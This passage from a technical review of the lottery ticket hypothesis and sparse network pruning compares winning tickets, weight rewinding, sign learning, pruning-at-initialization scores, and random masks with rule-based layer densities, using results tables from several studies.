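| ResNet-20, 0.1 | 16.8% | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| VGG-16, 0.01 | 5.5% | 91.7 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
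| VGG-16, warmup to 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.7 | 90.1 |
| VGG-16, 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 |

In five of the seven rows, the original initial weights bring the sparse network to within 0.2 points of the dense one, and new weights lower its score by 0.7 to 4.3 points. The mask adds little by itself. With new initial weights, it beats a random mask by more than a point only in the last row.

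In the two rows with a constant starting learning rate of 0.1, the original initial weights give no advantage, and the sparse networks fall about three points short. Frankle and colleagues write that in such cases the pruned networks are no more accurate than random ones. That holds for ResNet-20, but their pruned VGG-16 is 1.5 points more accurate than one with a random mask. The VGG-16 mask therefore still helps, perhaps because of its layer densities, even though the initial weights do not.

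### The lottery ticket conjecture

Frankle and Carbin also make a stronger conjecture, which they say they have not tested, that gradient descent trains a dense network by finding and training a well-initialized subnetwork. Dense networks would then be easier to train than sparse ones because they contain more candidate subnetworks. For example, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 weights from 100, but only about 5 × 10¹³ ways to choose 20 from 50.

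The lottery ticket hypothesis can be true even if the conjecture is false. Finding a winning ticket shows that one subnetwork could have learned the task alone. But dense training updates that subnetwork's weights together with all the others, so the result may depend on the others too.

Frankle and Carbin found that when the dense LeNet is trained, the ticket's weights move further from their initial values than the weights that pruning later removes. This rules out the simplest explanation of a ticket's success, that its initial weights are already close to their final values. It also fits the conjecture, since most of the learning seems to take place in the ticket. But as Frankle and Carbin point out, the difference could also result from magnitude pruning, which keeps weights that end up large, because a weight that has moved a long way is more likely to be large.

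### The learning-rate dispute

In the original lottery ticket paper, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets at a learning rate of 0.1 without warmup, either in VGG-19 or in ResNet-20, which they mislabelled ResNet-18. A rate of 0.01 gave ResNet-20 tickets with 89.5% accuracy, but the dense network reached 90.5% at 0.1. Warmup to 0.03 closed this gap. In VGG-19, warmup to 0.1 produced tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights and made the dense network about a percentage point more accurate.

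Liu and colleagues argued that the low learning rate explained the whole advantage of the original initial weights. They pruned networks for CIFAR-10 in one shot and trained each mask from both sets of initial weights, averaging over five runs.

| Network and share of weights removed | Learning rate | Dense | Original initial weights | New initial weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, 80% | 0.01 | 91.06 | 90.92 | 89.71 |
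| ResNet-50, 80% | 0.1 | 93.48 | 91.83 | 91.69 |
| ResNet-50, 95% | 0.01 | 91.06 | 87.76 | 87.20 |
| ResNet-50, 95% | 0.1 | 93.48 | 88.75 | 88.59 |
| VGG-16, 95% | 0.01 | 92.69 | 92.58 | 91.83 |
| VGG-16, 95% | 0.1 | 93.76 | 93.18 | 93.05 |

At 80% sparsity and the low learning rate, ResNet-50 is 1.2 points more accurate with its original weights than with new ones, and almost matches the dense network. At the high rate, the difference shrinks to 0.14 points, which is less than the variation between runs. New weights at the high rate also give higher accuracy (91.69%) than the original weights at the low rate (90.92%), so raising the learning rate helps more than keeping the original weights.

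A likely reason is that a low learning rate keeps weights closer to their initial values. The weights that end up large are then mostly those that started large, so the mask suits the initial values. Large early steps would weaken this link. In filter pruning, where the mask only sets the width of each layer, Liu and colleagues found no benefit from the original initial weights at either learning rate.

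These results suggest a stricter standard for winning tickets. At the dense network's best learning rate, a ticket should match the dense network and beat a network with the same mask but new initial weights. At 80% sparsity, the ResNet-50 ticket meets neither condition. The VGG-16 ticket at the same sparsity meets only the first, because the dense network, the ticket and the reinitialized network all score between 93.72% and 93.76%.

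Frankle and Carbin replied that sparsity matters too. They confirmed that VGG-19 can lose up to 80% of its weights, restart from new random values and still match the dense network. Beyond that point it needs suitable initial values, and with learning-rate warmup they found winning tickets at up to 98.5% sparsity. This answers the objection for VGG-19, which has many more weights than it needs. It doesn't explain why the original weights gave ResNet-50 no benefit at a learning rate of 0.1, even though both versions of the sparse network were well below the dense network's accuracy.

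### Rewinding to an early point in training

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis at Scale*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) reset the weights to their values from shortly after the start of training instead of from iteration 0. They used iteration 1,000 of 112,000 for VGG-19 and iteration 500 of 30,000 for ResNet-20, both about 1.4 epochs into training. With this change, the sparse networks matched the dense ones at the standard learning rate and without warmup. For VGG-19, resetting to iteration 100, about a seventh of an epoch in, gave most of the benefit.

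Rewinding also worked on ImageNet. A rewound ResNet-50 matched the dense network's accuracy with 79% of its weights pruned, and was only about one point less accurate with 89% pruned.

Rewinding in this sense resets the weights to their values from almost the start of training, much earlier than most of the rewinding used for retraining. Because these values are no longer random, Frankle and colleagues call the subnetworks "matching" rather than winning tickets. For larger networks at standard learning rates, there is evidence that a trainable sparse subnetwork exists early in training, but not that one exists at initialization, as the original hypothesis requires. This also makes the conjecture somewhat less appealing, because the subnetwork seems to need some dense training before it can train well on its own.

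For VGG-16 and ResNet-20, Frankle and colleagues mapped out how much pruning each kind of mask can tolerate, allowing a drop of 0.2 points:

| Network | Random masks match while they keep | Magnitude-pruning masks with rewinding match while they keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20 | more than 80% of weights | at least 13.4% |
| VGG-16 | more than 16.8% of weights | at least 1.2% |

A VGG-16 has more than 50 times as many weights as a ResNet-20. It can lose roughly five-sixths of them at random and still match the dense network on CIFAR-10, while a ResNet-20 can lose only a fifth.

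### Stability to training noise

Why should a few hundred iterations make such a difference? Training shows the images in random order and usually alters them at random, for example by flipping or cropping them. Two runs from identical weights therefore diverge. Frankle and colleagues tested whether the two runs still arrive at essentially the same solution:

1. Train a network for k iterations and make two copies.
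2. Train both copies to the end with different random orders and alterations, which gives final weights W₁ and W₂.
3. Measure the error E of the networks that lie on the straight line between them, with weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ for α from 0 to 1.

The instability is the highest error on this line minus the average error of the two end points:

max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

They call the network stable if this is below two percentage points. The test is strict, because two equally good solutions can fail it. For example, a tiny network that computes abx gives the same function with weights a = b = 1 as with a = b = −1, but halfway between them both weights are zero and so is the output.

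Of the dense networks, only LeNet was stable from the start. ResNet-20 became stable after 3% of its training, VGG-16 after 1.5% and the ImageNet ResNet-50 after 20%. Before a network becomes stable, the noise determines which solution it reaches.

The subnetworks from iterative magnitude pruning matched the accuracy of the dense networks only when the subnetworks were stable. With resetting to iteration 0, the subnetworks of LeNet were stable, as were those of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 trained with a low learning rate or warmup. These are the five rows of the earlier table where the original initial weights worked. At a constant starting learning rate of 0.1, the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 subnetworks were unstable and inaccurate. They became stable when rewound to iteration 500 for ResNet-20 and iteration 1,000 for VGG-16, and began to match the dense networks at about the same points. The pruned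 ResNet-50 became stable after five epochs, compared with 18 for the dense network.

Random masks and reinitialized networks never became stable or accurate at these sparsities, with LeNet a partial exception. Using weights from later in training did not help the random masks, so a few epochs of dense training evidently do not give every sparse network a better starting point.

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis at Scale* used a different test, comparing the ticket's weights after training alone with the same weights after training inside the dense network. When ResNet-20 restarted from iteration 0, the two sets of weights had moved at right angles to each other. When it restarted between iterations 250 and 500, they were more alike and accuracy improved. Shuffled masks showed little of this effect. Frankle and colleagues suggest that the weights of an unstable ticket no longer follow the path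 they took in the dense network, which is as bad as giving the ticket new weights, but they call their evidence circumstantial. In both tests, stability and accuracy appear together, but neither test changes stability alone to see whether accuracy changes too.

### Which part of the weights matters

An early experiment suggests that a winning ticket's success doesn't depend on the exact sizes of its initial weights. Frankle and Carbin added random noise to the initial weights of LeNet's winning ticket before training. Noise half as large as the spread of those weights barely changed the ticket's accuracy. Even with noise three times as large as the spread, the ticket did better than with entirely new initial weights.

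Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, proposed that the signs of the weights matter most. They took masks from LeNet and the three small convolutional networks and replaced the initial weights in three ways: with new random values, with the old values shuffled within each layer, or with one constant size per layer and a random sign. All three did worse than the original weights, but they worked well when each weight kept its original sign. With the signs kept, the constant sizes did as well as the original values.

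The noise experiment fits this account. If a weight is one standard deviation from zero, noise with half that standard deviation flips its sign about 2% of the time. Noise with three times that standard deviation flips it about 37% of the time, so most signs remain the same.

A ticket reset to its initial weights still benefits from the dense network's training, because the mask carries information from it. Zhou and colleagues applied the mask from a trained network to its initial weights and got nearly 40% accuracy on MNIST without training the weights, against 10% for guessing. A mask that kept only weights that ended up large and had not changed sign gave 80%, and replacing those weights with constants of the same sign raised accuracy to 86%. They suggest that magnitude pruning mostly zeroes weights that were already moving towards zero, so applying the mask partly trains the network.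 When they froze the pruned weights at their initial values instead of at zero, the networks usually trained less well.

### Why a sparse network gets stuck with the wrong signs

Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, analysed the smallest network in which the initial signs of the weights can prevent learning. It has one input and one hidden neuron, and computes f(x) = a · max(wx, 0). The task is to learn max(x, 0), and a and w start with equal absolute values. Gadhikar and Burkholz proved that training succeeds only if both weights start positive, so with random signs it fails three times out of four.

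Suppose w = −0.5 and x = 2. Then wx = −1, so the neuron's output and gradient are both zero. The positive inputs, which could correct w, therefore have no effect on it. The negative inputs activate the neuron, but their target output is zero, so training only shrinks a and w until the network outputs zero for every input.

Adding a second input that is irrelevant to the task, with value 1.5 and weight 1, changes the sum inside the neuron to −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the neuron is active and the gradient can push w above zero. Once w is positive, pruning can remove the second input. w keeps its correct sign if training then continues from the learned weights, but resetting the weights to their initial values makes w negative again, and the sparse network fails. A network in which a starts out negative still fails even with extra inputs, so keeping the learned weights reduces the failure rate from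 three in four to one in two.

In this example, the weight that survives pruning could not have learned the task without a connection that pruning later removed. This is a counterexample to the lottery ticket conjecture as a general account of dense training, but a network with one neuron provides little evidence of how common such cases are.

Experiments with ResNets on CIFAR and a reduced version of ImageNet are consistent with the analysis. With learning-rate rewinding, which keeps the trained weights, most signs settled in early rounds while the network was still fairly dense, whereas with weight rewinding they kept flipping from one round to the next. When Gadhikar and Burkholz ran weight rewinding with the signs and mask from learning-rate rewinding, it did equally well on CIFAR, even though it still reset the weights' magnitudes to their early values in every round.

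### Learned signs on ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues' experiments used the signs of the initial weights, but in larger networks the useful signs come from training. In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with three methods that remove 90% of the weights during training. AC/DC alternates between dense and sparse phases, RiGL keeps moving the connections, and STR gradually sets small weights to zero. The researchers then retrained the network with each final mask from various starting points.

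| Starting point for the final mask | AC/DC | RiGL | STR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None: accuracy of the original method | 74.68 | 73.75 | 73.65 |
| Final signs, random sizes | 74.88 | 73.74 | 73.77 |
| Signs from epoch 10, random sizes | 73.97 | 73.32 | 71.70 |
| Final sizes, random signs | 70.94 | 72.40 | 68.35 |
| Entirely new weights | 70.60 | 71.89 | 68.38 |

The learned signs are enough to restore full accuracy, while the learned sizes give almost no improvement over new weights. Signs from epoch 10 recover most of the difference for AC/DC and RiGL, and somewhat less for STR. This may explain why rewinding to an early epoch works, since many of the signs are settled by then.

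About half of the final weights have a different sign than they had at initialization, as expected by chance. The initial signs of this network therefore hold almost no information about the final solution. That information comes from the dense or partly dense phase of training.

With new weights, the learned masks also lose their advantage over random ones. A random mask of the same overall sparsity reaches 71.56%, more than the AC/DC and STR masks and only slightly less than RiGL's. A mask that took a full training run to find can evidently help very little without its signs, although the masks' layer densities differ, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of position.

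Gadhikar and colleagues designed Sign-In to help sparse networks find good signs without a dense phase. It writes every weight as a product of two trainable numbers and regularly rebalances them, which makes it easier for weights to cross zero. Sign-In raised accuracy with the random mask from 71.56% to 72.19%, still well below the accuracy of the methods that start dense. In the one-neuron network, it fixes the case where only *a* has the wrong sign, but the researchers prove that no continuous rewriting of the weights can fix a wrong sign in *w*, because the gradient vanishes when *w* reaches zero.

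### Fitting a mask to new initial weights

A mask might also fail with new weights because the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. Suppose the third neuron learns to detect vertical edges in one network, while the eleventh neuron does in another. A mask from the first network would keep the connections for detecting vertical edges on the third neuron, but the second network needs them on the eleventh.

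Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, tested whether reordering the mask solves this problem. They trained two dense networks, A and B, from different initial weights, and found a mask for A by magnitude pruning. For each layer, they then looked for the reordering π of A's neurons that brings their outputs on the training images closest to B's:

minimise ‖Z_B − πZ_A‖

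Z_A and Z_B hold the outputs of the layer's neurons. The researchers applied the same reordering to A's mask, reset B to an early epoch, and trained B with the reordered mask.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 95% of the weights removed and all networks reset to epoch 25. The last column shows what share of the gap between the first two results is closed by reordering.

| Width of ResNet-20 | A's weights, A's mask | B's weights, A's mask | B's weights, reordered mask | Gap closed |
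| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 90.43 | 87.00 | 88.24 | 36% |
| 4 times | 95.33 | 93.67 | 94.54 | 52% |
| 8 times | 95.93 | 94.93 | 95.63 | 70% |
| 16 times | 96.12 | 95.57 | 96.12 | 100% |

Reordering helps more in wider networks, where a close counterpart for each neuron is easier to find. In the last row, reordering recovers the whole gap, but that gap is only about half a point. On CIFAR-100, the same network recovers about two-thirds of a three-point gap. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 at 95% sparsity scores 68.07% with its own weights, 60.77% with another network's weights and 62.77% after reordering, so almost three-quarters of the gap remains. Adnan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to imperfect matching, since they used only a small part of the training data to match the neurons and the search doesn't guarantee the best order. The gap could also mean that the two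 networks learn features with no exact counterparts.

The method requires training both networks in full, so it is not a quicker way to get a sparse network. But it shows that a mask, once translated, can be useful with initial weights other than the ones it came from.

A ticket seems to lead back to much the same solution each time it is trained, in line with the stability experiments. When Adnan and colleagues trained one ticket five times with different data orders, the resulting networks disagreed on only 3.5% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10.7% for five networks with reordered masks and different initial weights. The tickets were individually more accurate, at 91.15% against 89.38%, but combining their predictions raised accuracy only to 91.43%, while combining those of the other five networks raised it to 91.75%.

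### Mask and weights together

The results below, from the same study, show how much the mask and the weights contribute, separately and together, in the standard ResNet-20 with 90% of the weights removed. The dense network reaches 92.76% accuracy.

| Mask | Weights from the start of training | Weights from epoch 25 | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the same network | 89.45 | 91.43 | 1.98 |
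| From another network, reordered | 88.59 | 89.97 | 1.38 |
| From another network, unchanged | 88.47 | 88.78 | 0.31 |

The mask and the weights do not contribute independently, because 25 epochs of training add two points with a matching mask and almost nothing with a mismatched one. Using the network's own mask adds one point at the start of training and 2.65 points at epoch 25. Reordering the mask has hardly any effect until the weights have had some training.

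The accuracy of a winning ticket therefore can't be split between the mask and the initial weights, because the value of each depends on the other. In larger networks, the term "initial weights" is also misleading, since most of these weights' value comes from signs that the network learns early in training.

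## Random masks fixed before training

Finding a winning ticket requires training the dense network first, often many times. Pruning at initialization would avoid that step if researchers could tell, before any training, which connections a network needs. In 2019 and 2020, researchers proposed several scores for identifying those connections. Two groups then shuffled the resulting masks within each layer and found that the networks trained just as well. This suggested the simpler method of setting how many weights each layer keeps and picking those weights at random. A large network pruned this way can match the dense network.

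### Three scores for untrained weights

The best-known methods give every weight a score, remove the worst-scoring weights in the whole network, and train the rest.

- SNIP scores a weight by |g · w|, where w is its initial value and g is the gradient of the error with respect to it. This estimates how much the error would change without the weight. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores 0.1. SNIP removes the lowest scores.
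- GraSP tries to keep the gradients large, so that the pruned network learns quickly. A weight's score is −w times its entry in Hg, where g now holds the gradients of all the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradients change as the weights change. A positive score means that removing the weight should make the gradients larger, so GraSP removes the highest scores.
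- SynFlow uses no training data. It makes every weight positive, feeds in an input of all ones and adds up the outputs. A weight's score is its size times the gradient of this sum. This equals the product of the weights along a path from input to output, added up over every path that uses the weight. SynFlow removes the lowest scores in 100 small rounds and recalculates them each time, which helps it avoid emptying a whole layer.

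Frankle and colleagues compared these methods with random pruning, magnitude pruning of the initial weights, and one-shot magnitude pruning of the trained network. The table shows the highest sparsity at which some of the methods matched the dense network's accuracy.

| Network and dataset | Random | SynFlow | SNIP | Magnitude after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 59% | 59% | 93.1% |
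| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 20% | 79% | 89.3% | 96.5% |

On ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 with ImageNet, early pruning methods matched the dense network only at sparsities where random pruning did too. Magnitude pruning after training matched it up to 73.8% sparsity on ResNet-20 and 67.2% on ResNet-50.

The 20% limit for random pruning of VGG-16 is far below the five-sixths reported in the winning-ticket experiments, where a drop in accuracy of up to 0.2 points still counted as a match. If accuracy falls slowly as sparsity rises, a slightly different tolerance can change the limit a lot.

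The measured effect of pruning also depends on how accurate the dense baseline is. The original SNIP paper reported that a VGG-16 became 0.3 points more accurate after losing 97% of its weights. Frankle and colleagues got almost the same accuracy from their pruned network, 92.1%, but their dense VGG-16 was 1.9 points more accurate than the one in the SNIP paper, so they measured a loss of 1.5 points from pruning.

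### Corrupted data and shuffled masks

Su and colleagues tested whether choosing a mask depends on the training data. They gave the training images random labels, scrambled their pixels, and used this corrupted data to choose masks for a ResNet-32 and a VGG-19. They then trained the pruned networks on the real CIFAR-10 images. For SNIP, GraSP and one-shot lottery tickets, masks from corrupted data worked as well as masks from real data.

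In their second test, they shuffled the masks within each layer. Accuracy did not drop for any of the three methods. The results on CIFAR-100 were similar.

Frankle and colleagues also found independently that shuffling a mask within each layer left accuracy unchanged or improved it, for masks from SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning of the initial weights. Drawing new initial weights for the pruned network did not change its accuracy.

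They also inverted the scores, so that each method removed the weights it ranked as most important. This lowered accuracy for SNIP, SynFlow and initial magnitudes, as expected, but not for GraSP. Keeping the weights that supposedly harm the gradients most worked as well as keeping those that help most, so GraSP's stated reason for choosing particular weights can't explain its accuracy.

Shuffling improved SynFlow's masks at high sparsities on two of the ResNets, probably because SynFlow tends to remove whole neurons. Suppose a neuron has one incoming weight of 0.5 and two outgoing weights of 0.2 and 0.6 that lead directly to the outputs. The incoming weight scores 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.4. If SynFlow removes the 0.6, the score falls to 0.1, and the incoming weight is then likely to be removed in the next round. At the highest sparsity where magnitude pruning after training still matched the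 dense VGG-16, SynFlow had removed 52% of the network's channels entirely, compared with 11% for SNIP. Shuffling reduced SynFlow's figure to 0%.

Magnitude pruning at initialization with a single threshold removes a much larger share of the weights from wide layers, because a standard initialization scheme gives those layers smaller weights. The scheme sets the standard deviation of the weights to √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. For 3-by-3 filters, this is √(2/576), or 0.059, with 64 incoming channels and 0.021 with 512. When Frankle and colleagues gave the weights in every layer the same standard deviation, magnitude pruning removed the same share from each layer, as fully random pruning does, and accuracy fell.

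These early methods mostly find layer densities. Which weights they keep within a layer hardly matters, at least for the networks in these tests.

### Masks from trained networks

Shuffling does harm a mask found by magnitude pruning after training if the surviving weights keep their trained values. Frankle and colleagues retrained such networks with the full learning-rate schedule. ResNet-20 matched the dense network up to 73.8% sparsity with the original mask, but only up to 49% with a shuffled mask or reinitialized weights.

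Su and colleagues could shuffle the masks of one-shot lottery tickets without losing accuracy, even though those masks also come from a trained network. Unlike networks that keep their trained weights, a lottery ticket resets its weights to their initial values. These values usually give no advantage at the standard learning rate of 0.1, which Su and colleagues used. They also report results with the trained values kept, for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, where the dense network scores 94.62%.

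| Mask and starting weights | 90% removed | 95% removed | 98% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random mask with chosen layer densities, initial weights | 92.97 | 91.60 | 89.10 |
| Magnitude mask, initial weights | 92.61 | 91.37 | 88.92 |
| Magnitude mask, trained weights shuffled among kept positions | 92.38 | 91.29 | 88.52 |
| Magnitude mask, trained weights | 94.14 | 93.02 | 90.83 |

When the trained weights are moved to different surviving positions in the same layer, the network does no better than one with a random mask. The networks in the last row are 1.2 to 1.7 points more accurate than those with random masks, but they were also fully trained before pruning. Using only half the data in the pruning step lowered their accuracy by about one point, so the data matters here too.

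To find out when exact positions begin to matter, Frankle and colleagues trained networks for a while, pruned them, and then ran the full training schedule. SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning produced more accurate networks when applied later. On ResNet-20, shuffling the magnitude masks began to lower accuracy once pruning happened about 5,000 iterations into the 62,560-iteration schedule. Random pruning gave the same accuracy no matter when it was applied, so the extra training alone did not cause the improvement.

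But the improvement was slow. ResNet-20 had to train for about 25,000 iterations before magnitude pruning matched a network that combined the weights from iteration 1,000 with the mask from the end of training. A good sparse network was therefore possible early on, but pruning with these scores could not produce one until training was about 40% complete.

### Setting layer densities by rule

If the early methods contribute only layer densities, a simple formula might replace them. Su and colleagues looked at the densities that SNIP, GraSP and lottery tickets produced and saw that they usually fell with depth. For a ResNet with L layers, they made the density of layer l proportional to

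(L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1)

and then scaled all the densities to reach the target sparsity. In a 32-layer network, this number falls from 1,056 for the first layer to 6 for the second-last. The final linear layer always keeps 30% of its weights. For VGG networks, they also divided the number by l², so that density falls faster. They chose the surviving positions at random and called the resulting networks random tickets.

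The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Method | VGG-19, 90% removed | VGG-19, 98% removed | ResNet-32, 90% removed | ResNet-32, 98% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, density falls with depth | 93.77 | 92.45 | 92.97 | 89.10 |
| Random, equal densities | 91.30 | 86.31 | 91.78 | 86.52 |
| Random, density rises with depth | 91.79 | 87.22 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| SNIP | 93.65 | 81.37 | 92.81 | 87.94 |
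| GraSP | 93.01 | 91.90 | 92.79 | 89.21 |

Random tickets match or beat SNIP and GraSP almost everywhere, but they match the dense networks, which score 93.70% and 94.62%, only for VGG-19 at 90% sparsity. Giving every layer the same density lowers accuracy by one to six points, and densities that rise with depth reduce the ResNet to chance accuracy on the ten classes. For VGG-19 at 98% sparsity, SNIP has a low average accuracy and varies widely between runs because it can leave some layers with hardly any weights.

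Well-chosen layer densities also help when masks come from trained networks. At 98% sparsity, a VGG-19 pruned by magnitude with one threshold for the whole network reached only 10% accuracy, even with trained weights and a restarted learning rate. When Su and colleagues set each layer's density by their rule and kept its largest trained weights, the network reached 93.52%.

Su and colleagues' formula depends on a layer's position. Deeper layers usually have more channels, so a rule based on size can have a similar effect. The most common is the Erdős–Rényi-Kernel rule (ERK), named after a mathematical model of random graphs:

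density ∝ (n_in + n_out + w + h) / (n_in × n_out × w × h)

Here n_in and n_out are the numbers of incoming and outgoing channels, and w and h are the width and height of the kernel. The denominator is the number of weights in the layer, so the number of weights kept is proportional to the numerator.

Take a network with two 3-by-3 layers, one from 64 channels to 64 and the other from 512 to 512, and keep 10% of the weights overall:

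1. The layers have 36,864 and 2,359,296 weights, so the network keeps 239,616.
2. The numerators are 64 + 64 + 3 + 3 = 134 and 512 + 512 + 3 + 3 = 1,030.
3. Dividing 239,616 in the ratio 134 to 1,030 gives 27,585 weights to the first layer and 212,031 to the second.
4. The densities are therefore about 75% and 9%.

If both layers had the same density, each filter would keep about 58 weights in the narrow layer and about 461 in the wide one. ERK keeps about 431 and 414, which is more than seven times as many in the narrow layer and only a tenth fewer in the wide one. Pruning with one threshold on the initial magnitudes, given the standard deviations above, would produce densities of about 55% in the narrow layer and 9% in the wide one. This helps explain why such a crude method competes with SNIP and SynFlow.

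No single set of densities is best. On ResNet-20, SynFlow removes less than 30% of the weights in the early layers and GraSP removes more than 60%, but Frankle and colleagues found that the best and worst early pruning methods differed by less than one point of accuracy at 73.8% sparsity. GraSP's densities were the closest to those of magnitude pruning after training, but GraSP was not the most accurate early method. Sensible densities prevent large losses of accuracy, but they don't replace the information in a trained mask and its weights.

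### Why larger networks tolerate random masks

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested random masks on networks of many sizes. They chose the layer densities in advance, picked the positions at random and kept the mask fixed throughout training. They took some densities from ERK and others from SNIP, but discarded SNIP's choice of which weights to keep. This group is different from the one that trained filter-pruned networks from scratch.

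On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 could hardly match their dense versions even at 10% or 20% sparsity. ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 matched theirs at 60% to 70%. Widening a ResNet-20 had a similar effect to making it deeper. Giving every layer the same density worked less well than ERK or SNIP densities in small networks but did as well in large ones, where every layer has plenty of weights to spare.

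The table gives the accuracies for several of these networks, all with random masks. One is a Wide ResNet-50, which has more channels than an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Network and dataset | Sparsity | ERK densities | SNIP densities | Dense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 91.57 | 91.86 | 92.37 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 93.21 | 93.27 | 93.14 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 93.46 | 93.27 | 93.34 |
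| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60% | 76.28 | 77.55 | 78.11 |
| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 70% | 74.50 | 76.81 | 78.11 |
| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 85% | 68.93 | 73.48 | 78.11 |

A ResNet-56 has about 850,000 weights, so at 70% sparsity it keeps about 255,000, slightly fewer than a dense ResNet-20. The pruned network is still roughly three-quarters of a percentage point more accurate than the ResNet-20. Depth and width evidently remain useful when most connections are missing.

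These results largely reconcile the optimistic and pessimistic reports about random pruning. Liu and colleagues mention one earlier study in which random sparse networks with 20% of the weights matched dense ones, and contrast it with Frankle and colleagues' finding that 80% of the weights were necessary. The studies used different networks, training settings and layer densities.

Randomly pruned networks have a harder time matching dense ones on ImageNet. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 never did so at the sparsities tested, which started at 30%. ResNet-101 and Wide ResNet-50 matched their dense versions at 30% to 50% sparsity. At 60%, Wide ResNet-50 was 0.6 points below the dense network with SNIP densities and 1.8 points below with ERK. The gap between SNIP and ERK grew from 1.3 points at 60% sparsity to 4.6 at 85%. The two masks differ only in their layer densities, so these densities clearly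 affect accuracy. Liu and colleagues connect the gap to the size of the gradients early in training.

SNIP sets its densities using gradients from training images, so the better of the two masks isn't entirely independent of the data. The images may not matter much, since SNIP produced equally good masks from corrupted data on CIFAR-10. ERK sets densities from the layer shapes alone. Leaving the final layer dense and removing more weights elsewhere improved ERK's accuracy on ImageNet, but SNIP densities still gave higher accuracy.

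The sparse networks also had a small advantage in training on ImageNet, because they trained for 100 epochs and the dense ones for 90. Liu and colleagues write that a randomly pruned Wide ResNet-50 can outperform the dense one. This could be true only below 60% sparsity, since the dense network is clearly ahead at 60% and above. The ten extra epochs might account for a narrow win at those lower sparsities.

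Random pruning looks better when compared with a dense network of equal size. A randomly pruned Wide ResNet-50 with SNIP densities and as many weights as a dense ResNet-50 is about two points more accurate, but it needs twice as much computation per image.

Liu and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-10, random sparse networks often matched or beat dense ones at estimating how likely their predictions were to be correct and at detecting images from a different dataset. Mild sparsity also made the largest ResNets more resistant to images altered to cause errors. On ImageNet, only the larger networks matched their dense versions on these measures, as was the case for accuracy.

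### Searching for a better mask

Random masks with the same layer densities might still differ in quality, so one could draw many and train the best. Farahani (2024), in *Random Search as a Baseline for Sparse Neural Network Architecture Search*, tried this with a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Farahani drew roughly 500 random masks, tested each untrained network on validation images and trained the one that did best. That network lost its advantage during training and ended up no more accurate than one with an unselected random mask.

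These masks removed whole neurons. With 80% of the neurons removed, test accuracy was about 15% lower than the dense network's. This is much heavier pruning than removing 80% of the individual weights, because it leaves only about 4% of the weights in most layers.

A more directed search can find better masks. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, argue that scores such as SNIP's fail because they judge each weight separately. If two weights do the same job, the network can lose either one safely, but not both. Concrete Ticket Search instead adjusts the whole mask together:

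1. Train the dense network briefly, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a trainable probability of staying in the network.
3. Use these probabilities to draw random multipliers, most of them close to 0 or 1, and apply them to the weights.
4. Adjust the probabilities so that the sparse network's predictions move closer to the dense network's, while the expected density stays near the target.
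5. After many repetitions of steps 3 and 4, keep the weights with the highest probabilities and train them.

The table compares methods on a ResNet-20 that keeps 1.44% of its weights. The dense network reaches 92.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Computation is in epochs and includes both finding the mask and training the sparse network.

| Method | Computation | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GraSP | 160 | 62.59 |
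| SNIP | 160 | 67.73 |
| SynFlow | 161 | 70.18 |
| Concrete Ticket Search | 320 | 80.26 |
| Iterative magnitude pruning with rewinding | 3,058 | 80.90 |

Concrete Ticket Search scores ten points higher than SynFlow and nearly matches iterative magnitude pruning with about a tenth of the computation. At 99.3% sparsity, it scores 74.0%, compared with 68.3% for iterative pruning. It also did better than random pruning, but it used twice as much computation as the early methods, and a randomly pruned network could have been trained for longer with the same amount.

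Shuffling the mask within layers lowered accuracy, particularly at high sparsity. Shuffling also lowered the accuracy of a version that ran the search at initialization, as did new initial weights. Pruning at initialization can therefore find useful individual connections, even though SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow do not. Arora and Teuscher found that the methods other than random pruning chose fairly similar layer densities, so their advantage probably comes from the exact connections they keep.

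The main version of the method starts the search after 7.5 epochs of dense training for ResNet-20 and 18 epochs for ResNet-50, so it is not strictly pruning at initialization.

The advantage is also much smaller at moderate sparsities. With 90% of the weights removed, a ResNet-50 from Concrete Ticket Search scored 66.3% on ImageNet, 8.5 points below its dense network. Iterative pruning reached 71.3%. At the same sparsity, GraSP lost 9.2 points in Frankle and colleagues' experiments, and a randomly masked network reached 71.56% in Gadhikar and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is rough because these studies used different training settings, but it provides no evidence that the searched mask beats a good random one at this sparsity.

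### Masks that change during training

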